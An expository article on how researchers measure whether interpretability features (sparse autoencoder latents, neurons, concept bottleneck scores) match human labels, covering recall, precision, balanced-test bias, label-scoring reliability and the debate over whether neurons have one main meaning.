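When comparing a feature with human labels, which inputs it misses matters as much as how many. A latent could have 98% recall on words starting with S and 0% on "short", and a random sample of those words might not include "short". Similarly, a deception feature could have high overall recall but never fire on one kind of deception. To find such a gap, researchers have to measure recall on subgroups, and they have to guess which subgroups to check.

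Later work treats absorption as a standard defect to test for. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a test for it alongside others such as sparse probing and unlearning. Tian and colleagues estimated recall without labelled data. They consider absorption a special case of low recall and found that average recall also falls as SAEs get wider.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for absorption in SAEs trained on images, including designs meant to arrange latents from general to specific. They measured how often a general latent (tennis) fires when a specific one (tennis racket) does. They also checked for a soft form of absorption, in which the general latent still fires but weakens as the specific one strengthens. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies. These measures need no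 human labels, but they depend on pairing the right latents.

### Board states as ground truth

In a board game, the list of moves determines the position exactly, so a disagreement between label and feature cannot come from careless annotation or a vague concept. Karvonen and colleagues used this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024). They trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves, and compared the latents with properties of the board, such as which piece stands on a square.

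A comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes on board-game models used two measures. Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property and averages over the properties. Board reconstruction selects latents with a precision of at least 95% for some property and tests how well they recover the board position together. Suppose three latents each fire only on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has a recall of one third and an F1 of 0.5, so coverage for this property is only 0.5, even though the three latents together identify every such position. Low coverage can therefore mean that the SAE has split a property among several latents without losing it. The SAEs did worse than linear probes on both measures, so they missed some information present in the models.

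*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) raises the concern that the properties used in such tests may be meaningful to people but may not be the ones the model computes with. For example, early work on Othello needed complex probes to read the colour of each piece from a model's activations, but Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that simple linear probes work if the label is whether the piece belongs to the player about to move. A feature that tracked whose piece it was perfectly would look useless when tested against colour labels, because it would fire on about half of the black pieces and half of the white ones if each side is to move half the time. Exact labels therefore don't guarantee that the researcher has labelled the right property.

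Makelov and colleagues therefore chose a task whose mechanism had already been studied, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The labels are the two names and their order, which earlier work had found to matter inside the model. They built a reference feature for each label by averaging activations, then compared SAE latents with these reference features. SAEs trained on such sentences contained interpretable latents, and editing with some types of SAE changed the names in the model's internal state about as effectively as editing with the reference features. The SAEs also tended to split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents. The method gives a fairer comparison, but only for tasks already analysed in detail.

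### Protein regions and the unit of recall

A protein language model processes the chain of amino acids in a protein much as an ordinary language model processes tokens. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2, and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate binding sites, functional domains and other properties of proteins. Many more latents than single neurons matched one of these annotations. The labels are less exact than board states because a region may have a property that no one has recorded, and a latent that correctly fires there is counted as wrong.

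InterPLM counts precision per amino acid but recall per region. A region counts as found if the latent fires on at least one amino acid in it. Suppose a dataset has ten regions of one type, each 100 amino acids long. A latent fires on three amino acids in each of nine regions, and on three amino acids outside the ten regions.

| | Recall per amino acid | Recall per region |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 27/30 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% |
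| Recall | 27/1,000 = 2.7% | 9/10 = 90% |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The same latent is nearly useless by the count in one column and very good by the count in the other. Counting by region is justified if the question is whether a protein contains such a region, because a latent that fires only at a characteristic point in the annotated stretch has still detected the region. The same reasoning applies to a feature that fires only on "angry" in a longer highlighted phrase. Counting by region is not justified for finding where the region begins and ends, or for choosing which amino acids to change in an experiment.

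Counting recall by region also makes long regions easier to find by chance. A latent that fired on a random 1% of amino acids would fire at least once in 63% of regions of 100 amino acids, but in only 10% of regions of ten. If the long regions made up 30% of the amino acids, the latent's precision would be 30% and its F1 about 0.41, compared with 0.02 when recall is counted per amino acid. An F1 with recall per region therefore needs to be compared with the F1 of a latent that fires at random at the same rate on the same regions.

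## Testing whether a feature's written label predicts its activations

Labelled datasets cover only a few of the concepts that an SAE with tens of thousands of latents might contain. For most latents, researchers have a language model write a short label, such as "days of the week", and check whether it predicts when the latent fires. If the label is accurate, the latent should fire on each text that fits it and stay inactive on the rest, but the usual scores test this on a small and unrepresentative selection of texts.

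### Simulating a neuron from its label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the procedure for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

1. Run many short excerpts of text through GPT-2 XL and find the five on which the neuron reaches its highest activations.
2. Have GPT-4 read these excerpts with their activations and write a label.
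3. Have GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation on each token of ten excerpts, using only the label. Five of the ten contain top activations and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activations, known as the simulation score.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority had low scores. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to the Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent many concepts, or one for which people have no word. It also warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation, which could fail on other kinds of text.

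### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests for SAE latents that need less compute. They argued that since a latent is inactive on almost all text, a label should mainly predict whether the latent fires, and how strongly it fires matters less.

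In detection, a language model is given the label and some excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a latent fires on the word "return" only in financial news. The label "the word 'return'" would do well in fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but it would do worse in detection if the test included excerpts about returning home.

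To check the automatic scores, people rated how well 81 labels fitted excerpts of text. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In a 2026 audit, by contrast, experts gave each neuron one main meaning themselves.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the choice of examples affects the label. When the labelling model was given only the strongest activations, it produced narrow labels that ruled out non-activating text well but missed many weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations led to broader labels that were sometimes too vague. A test that used only the strongest activations would favour the narrow labels, because it would leave out the weaker activations they miss.

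### What a balanced test hides

To compare labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 excerpts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. But they estimate that in ordinary text, less than 0.01% of excerpts activate the latent.

The difference is still very large for a latent that fires ten times as often, on one input in 1,000. Suppose someone uses a label to predict firing, and predicts "yes" for 90% of the inputs on which the latent fires and for 10% of the others. On a balanced test, this rule is right 90% of the time. On a million ordinary inputs, it gives the following results.

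| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits the label** | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| **Does not fit** | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The latent fires on only 900 of the 100,800 inputs that fit the label, so the rule predicts firing with a precision of about 0.9%. If we instead treat the latent as a detector of the labelled concept, the same 0.9% is its recall, and its precision is 90% because 90% of the inputs on which it fires fit the label. Precision and recall swap when we treat the label, rather than the feature, as the prediction.

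The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.09% for half of the rule's "yes" predictions to be right. A sample of 100 non-activating excerpts is far too small to measure a rate that low. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would make no false alarms in 37% of such samples, although only about 8% of its "yes" predictions would be right on ordinary text.

A balanced test can still show that a label is related to the feature, since random guessing gets only 50% right, and it can help compare labels. But most of the non-activating excerpts are easy to classify, because random text rarely contains anything close to the concept. Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature are harder, and a random sample may contain none.

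### High-scoring neuron labels, phrase by phrase

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for those cases among the neurons that Bills and colleagues had labelled. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each.

For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the label. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and left out the incorrect and ambiguous ones. A neuron counted as firing on a phrase if its activation was above 0 on any token.

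On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (recall), and 50% of the phrases on which they fired fit the label (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as the prediction. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired labels with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for a sentence about Wednesday but not for one about Thursday, and also fired for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

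The labels clearly contain information about the neurons, but they are unreliable for single inputs. The simulation score did not help to find the better ones, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. (All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow makes a strong correlation less likely.)

The precision of 0.50 is less certain than the recall. It depends on how many sentences of each kind the test included, so it may not hold for ordinary text. The threshold of 0 also counts weak activations, although GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest ones. A higher threshold might well raise precision, but it would probably lower recall.

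Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score so well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Simulation uses five top-activating excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. The label will almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't fire on one of the two years in the label.

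It can also be unclear what a label predicts. One neuron has the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation has to be. Similarly, counting the errors of the neuron labeled "mentions of pizza and related food items" requires first deciding whether mozzarella is included.

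### Recall without a written label

If a feature does not activate on a third of the inputs that fit its label, the feature may be unreliable or the label may be too broad. In the study of generated texts described earlier, Tian and colleagues removed the second possibility by testing recall without a label. For each SAE latent, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short activating excerpts, ten with top activations, and wrote ten similar texts that should also activate the latent. In early trials, including an automatic label in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

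They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma 2 SAE with about a million latents, and 2,061 passed their filters. Of these, 1,347 scored as interpretable, including the 82 with a recall of 0.5 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one latent's recall. But if all 1,347 had a true recall of 0.9, we would expect only about two to score 0.5 or less by chance, so most of the 82 probably have a recall well below 0.9. Eight interpretable latents had a recall of zero, but three of these results may be artefacts, because the new texts began with the activating words and had no earlier context.

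Raters who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from real examples. They rated all 16 texts written for a different latent as weakly related or unrelated. Even if the other 21% of the non-activating texts were unfair tests, excluding them would raise a measured recall of 0.5 only to about 0.56.

Average recall was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The decline also appeared in a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs of seven types, including one type designed to avoid problems with scaling.

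The filters make these averages higher than they would be for all latents. A latent had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples from two million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it after Tian and colleagues shortened them. These rules excluded 51% of latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. The decline remained when they changed the 90% cut-off. In the 112 smaller SAEs, average recall was 0.83 before that cut-off and 0.98 after it, which implies an average of roughly 0.55 for the latents it excluded. Some of those latents may need more context than a short excerpt provides.

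This method measures only recall. A latent that fired on every text would get a perfect score, so the result needs to be paired with a measure of precision.

### Scores that overlook a wrong label

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million inputs and a label fits exactly those 1,000. Any useful score should fall if we narrow the label to fit only half of those inputs, or broaden it to fit 1,000 others as well.

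| Measure | Exact label | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Per-input agreement | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| AUROC for predicting firing from the label | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures with these two changes, using neurons and probes from vision and language models as well as simulated neurons. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in every test. Only five passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

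Most failures come from rare concepts. When a feature is inactive on 99.9% of inputs, true negatives make up most of the per-input agreement, so doubling the number of inputs the label covers barely changes the score. The AUROC in the table also barely falls when a label is too broad. The AUROC for probes is computed in the opposite direction, using the activation to predict the label, and barely falls when the label is too narrow.

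Whether a measure works can depend on how inputs are sampled. Correlation passed both tests on random samples. But with strongly activating inputs making up half the sample, as in simulation scoring, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when their labels were made too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why the labels tested by Huang and colleagues had high simulation scores but much lower F1.

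They also tested the measures on neurons with a known meaning, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one class. Each measure had to score correct labels higher than incorrect ones. Correlation on random samples did best, with an AUPRC of 0.88, and correlation on the mixed samples reached 0.66.

Rare features are hard to test with random samples. If a feature fires on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will probably contain no firings. Researchers can sample activating and non-activating inputs separately and weight the results by how common each kind is, but they still need enough non-activating inputs to measure a very low false-alarm rate.

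### Average scores and single labels

A score may also depend on details unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 SAE latents in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. Each table cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

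| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but each method's ten best latents from one random draw of examples overlapped with its ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing, which correlated most strongly with human ratings in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

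The averages did not show this variation, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. An average over many latents can therefore be stable while the score of any one latent is mostly noise, just as a feature's rate can match the human rate when its individual firings do not match the human labels. Some of the variation in a latent's score between collections may be real, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code, but that does not explain variation between two random draws from the same collection.

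The low coefficients do not show how large the errors were, because even small errors would produce an intraclass correlation near zero if the latents were all about equally easy to describe. Still, anyone who picks a latent because its label scored 0.9 should score it again on new examples. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices in the procedure accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

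Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a different limit on averages in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. In many settings, the average fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a high average does not show that an SAE has found concepts the network learned.

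The labels may still be accurate. Even in a random network, the same word produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on that word, and a label naming the word will predict the latent's activations well. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance.

Another measure, the range of tokens a latent fires on, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the later layers of trained networks, latents tended to fire on a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks kept firing on only one or a few. A score for how well labels predict activations cannot show this difference, because a label for a single word can be as accurate as one for an abstract concept.

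### A two-way standard

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on SAEs for GPT-4, proposed a strict standard in an online discussion. Gao considers a feature explainable only if people can follow some procedure that predicts an activation if and only if the feature activates. If the activating texts share a property, the feature must also fire on other texts with that property. Gao's example was a GPT-2 neuron that seemed to represent the word "stop" but stayed inactive on most occurrences of it. It turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop".

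Gao also suggested testing a whole SAE by replacing its real activations with ones predicted from the labels, running the rest of the model and measuring how much worse it predicts text. Gao expected almost all existing SAEs to do terribly. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate part of one layer. A second language model predicted each transcoder neuron's activation from the neuron's label and the surrounding text. The original model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's whole output with zeros. They got similar results with an SAE.

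This is strong evidence that the labels were not accurate enough to replace the activations, though each label may still have been informative. Small error rates add up across thousands of features. Suppose an SAE has 32,000 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. If predictions from the labels had a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, they would correctly mark about 29 latents as active on each token and wrongly mark about 3,200.

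In a later paper, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) question whether an interpretable feature needs a short written label. They count a latent as interpretable if people can tell activating from non-activating examples. Their test shows a person five excerpts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and asks which is the odd one out. They took the test themselves on 105 latents and were right 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations.

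People can therefore often recognise what a latent's examples have in common without putting it into words. But the test is easier than Gao's standard, because someone who saw four excerpts with "don't stop" could reject a fifth about cooking without realising that "stop" alone doesn't activate the neuron.

A label that fails the two-way standard can still be useful. Despite the error rates they found, Huang and colleagues think such labels can help researchers explore hypotheses about a model. "Stop" would be a reasonable first label for Gao's neuron, because it suggests which sentences to test next, and those tests would lead to the better label. It is also correct in one direction, since the word is present whenever the neuron responds to "don't stop" or "won't stop". The label therefore helps explain why the neuron fired on a given sentence, but anyone who used the neuron to find every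 sentence containing "stop" would miss most of them.

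## Expert audits that give each neuron one main meaning

An expert can study what activates a neuron and judge whether those inputs share a theme, instead of scoring a written label automatically. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the AI company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated that most neurons in a modern language model pass this kind of audit. He presented the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary. The essay attracted attention partly because he had started the 2023 OpenAI project that found good labels for very few neurons.

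### The estimates and the judgements behind them

The main estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model whose neurons can take large positive or large negative values. Cammarata treats each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The share with one main job would be lower if he counted whole neurons. If the audit covers both poles of every neuron, the 10% of poles without one main job could belong to 10% to 20% of neurons. The other 80% to 90% would have one main job at each pole, but a neuron's two jobs could be unrelated.

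Whether a neuron has one job is partly a matter of judgement. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats such additions as offshoots of the main job. He contrasts it with superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings".

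The result also depends on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related topics, not arbitrary ones. Among strong activations in sets he had examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that these samples were small. He considers all such percentages rough and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a number.

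Some neurons that seem to mix meanings turn out to have a common theme on closer inspection. One neuron that mostly fired on "pr" also fired on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and translating the Bengali suggested the same theme. This is good evidence that the examples are related, since a random set of addresses would be unlikely to fit the theme. But an auditor who keeps searching when examples look unrelated, and stops once a theme appears, can only raise the share of neurons judged to have one main meaning. Auditors should look equally hard for exceptions to themes that seem obvious.

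### Why the 1.7% and the 70% are different measures

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning. The earlier project could interpret only 1.7%. The margin of error for a sample this size is about four percentage points. The two percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

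The 1.7% came from the simulation score, which measures how well a language model can predict a neuron's activations from its label. That is about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons, several times as many as scored at least 0.8, so the cut-off was probably below 0.8. A neuron could score below the cut-off because it had no single theme, because GPT-4 missed the theme, or because its label was right but too vague to predict activations. GPT-4's mistakes probably explain some of the low scores. Bills and colleagues found that it wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores improved when it revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples.

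The 70% is based on a judgement that a neuron's activations have a unifying theme, which doesn't require predicting them. The "do it yourself" neuron could pass this test and still get a poor simulation score, because someone given only the label "iy" would not expect it to fire on that phrase. Better tools may have revealed many themes that GPT-4 missed, but we can't tell how many from the two percentages.

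A like-for-like comparison would apply the 2023 score to the new labels. At the 2023 rate, about nine of the 500 neurons would have passed, so even a rise to 100 neurons would be a large improvement. The jump from 1.7% to 90% is even harder to interpret because the model also changed, and thezvi points out that this comparison is not like-for-like either.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

The most famous neuron in the dispute is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. The 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). The neuron became a standard example of one with unrelated meanings.

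Cammarata now thinks the cats and cars that activate the neuron share a V shape. The V shape also accounts for the neuron's response to pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes inhibit the neuron. Cammarata first wrote that it was a V-shape neuron and not a cat-and-car neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision clarified that it still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

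A broader name can cover more of a neuron's activations but be worse at predicting whether the neuron fires on any one image. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 20 show cat faces and 20 show car fronts. A neuron fires on 15 of each and on ten others, of foxes and pool tables. The broader name "V shape" fits all 40, but it also fits 260 photographs on which the neuron doesn't fire, showing things like roofs, collars and folded paper.

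| Name for the neuron | Photographs that fit | Fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face or car front | 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| V shape | 300 | 40 | 100% | 13% |

"V shape" covers every photograph on which the neuron fires, so precision rises to 100%. But someone who used the name to predict firing would be wrong about 87% of the photographs that contain a V, so F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.24.

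These numbers are invented, and the real neuron may do better. A more exact name, such as "a V-shaped outline that fills most of the image", might have both high precision and high recall. It would also make the claim easier to test, because "V" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether a cat's legs form one.

Researchers could test within categories whether the neuron responds to a V shape. If it does, it should fire more on cat faces with a pointed outline than on cat faces turned so that the outline disappears. It should also respond about as strongly to a roof as to an equally pointed cat. A much weaker response to the roof would mean the neuron responds to something about cats in addition to the shape.

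In earlier work on the same network, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found that they could split some neurons with several meanings into features with fewer. The autoencoders also revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. This does not refute Cammarata, because a neuron with one broad meaning can also be split into narrower ones. When Cammarata trained networks of different sizes, the smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. He disputes that networks combine concepts arbitrarily. He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

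### Different datasets, different meanings

A theme can also depend on which texts the auditor sees. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, whose strongest examples suggested different meanings in different datasets. Two auditors working from different datasets could each have found a clear theme that fit their own examples but failed on new text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from studying single neurons.

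Two experts who agree on a neuron's meaning may both be wrong if they looked at the same examples. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) relates the choice of data to one purpose of interpretability, which is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has yet observed. A label that fits ordinary web text may not hold in those situations.

### Objections and the companion paper

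IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Others, including Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, stressed that the findings had not been peer reviewed.

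Cammarata's essay anticipated the objection that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", and argues that the reason meanings share a neuron matters more. It describes polysemanticity as often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because a better explanation may reveal a common theme. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but it makes the claim that a neuron has one meaning hard to disprove unless the proposed theme must yield testable predictions.

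The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, does test predictions. It studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output, a method that relies less on human judgment of whether two topics are related. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far exceeded that of the others. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, so the label "Colorado" could fit the neuron well overall and still be wrong for a particular text.

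AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. As with the balanced tests of SAE labels, precision on ordinary text can still be low. If the neuron fired in 1% of passages, and the judge misclassified 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, only 16% of its positive predictions would be right.

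The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's performance, and then replaced it with activations predicted from its description. In the range of strong activations, this restored 73% of the performance that could be recovered. The earlier attempt to replace a whole transcoder with predictions from labels did much worse, about as badly as replacing the transcoder's output with zeros, but it simulated many neurons together.

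Focusing on strong activations is reasonable if weak ones have little effect. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, even though these are a smaller share of their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

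This adds to Nanda's concern about completeness. The 2.9% result came from keeping 320 neurons in each layer for each token. If Cammarata's 90% figure applied to those neurons, about 32 of the 320 would have no single main meaning.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic judged neurons by what they contribute to a model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 contributes "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of when it fires does not include John, but its output has an obvious common meaning.

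A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is evidence about single inputs, but it does not establish that a neuron has one meaning across inputs. A neuron could contribute "John" in one text and "tornado" in another without ever contributing both at once.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comes closer to the comparison with labelled inputs. It chose neurons by the examples that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their apparent meanings were therefore useful for judging single texts, at least for neurons chosen for this purpose.

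### A per-input test of one main meaning

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test the experts' labels on inputs that the experts had not seen.

1. Draw neurons at random. For each pole, have an expert write one short label and set an activation threshold.
2. Collect new inputs from several datasets, covering strong, weak and zero activations. Add inputs that fit the label or nearly fit it, chosen without looking at the neuron's activations.
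3. Ask several people who cannot see the activations whether each input fits the label.
4. Calculate precision and recall, weighting the inputs by how common they are in ordinary data, and compare the results with how well people agree with one another.

The same inputs could test a rival label that lists separate meanings, such as "cat faces or car fronts". Cammarata's reading would gain support if the single theme predicted activations at least as well as the list. If only the list predicted them well, anyone interpreting a single input would have to treat the neuron as having several meanings, even if those meanings had a common origin.

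The audit also needs a control, because people can find themes even in unrelated examples. Researchers could mix examples from unrelated neurons and ask experts whether each set has one main meaning, without telling them that the sets are mixed. If experts found one in half of these artificial sets, and always recognised a real one, the correction used for "classify and count" would reduce the estimated share of neurons with one main meaning from 70% to (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 40%.

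## Concept bottleneck models trained on class-level labels

The neurons in the expert audits learned without concept labels, so people had to work out their meanings afterwards. A concept bottleneck model learns from concept labels and has one feature for each named concept. We expect these features to match human judgements of single inputs well, but only if the training labels describe single inputs. In the dataset researchers most often use to test these models, the labels describe whole bird species.

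### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design with two parts. The first part, *g*, turns an image *x* into a score for each concept, such as "black wing" or "hooked bill". The second part, *f*, predicts the class from those scores alone:

predicted class = *f*(*g*(*x*))

A person can read the scores, change one that looks wrong and see how the predicted class changes. For example, a radiologist who recognises that an apparent bone spur is an artefact can correct the bone spur score, and the model will regrade the arthritis.

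The two parts can learn separately or together. In independent training, *f* learns from the human concept labels, and in sequential training it learns from the scores that *g* produces. Joint training minimises both kinds of error at once:

total loss = class loss + λ × sum of concept losses

A small λ lets the class task reshape the concept scores, which may then drift away from the concepts they are named after.

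Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Each X-ray had its own concept labels, mostly from a single radiologist. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologist's values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 severity scale. The bird photographs did not have their own individual concept labels by the time the models were trained.

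### A majority vote for each species

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert judged the attributes. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy for training. Some attributes are nearly synonyms, so one worker might call a belly red and another call it rufous (reddish-brown).

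They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow photograph received it. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112. They acknowledged that the vote ignores hidden body parts and differences by sex or age, but thought the approximation was mostly true for this dataset.

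Suppose that 60 of a species' 100 photographs show a black wing, and the other 40 show a paler bird or no wing. The majority vote labels all 100 "black wing", so 40 of the labels don't match their photographs.

| Model | Accuracy on class-level labels | Accuracy on true image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the species and copies its label | 100% | 60% |
| Judges each wing correctly | 60% | 100% |

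Training on the class-level labels penalises the second model for 40 correct answers. The first model can get a perfect concept score without using any image of a wing. With a lookup table of each species' labels, it could get a perfect score on all 112 concepts.

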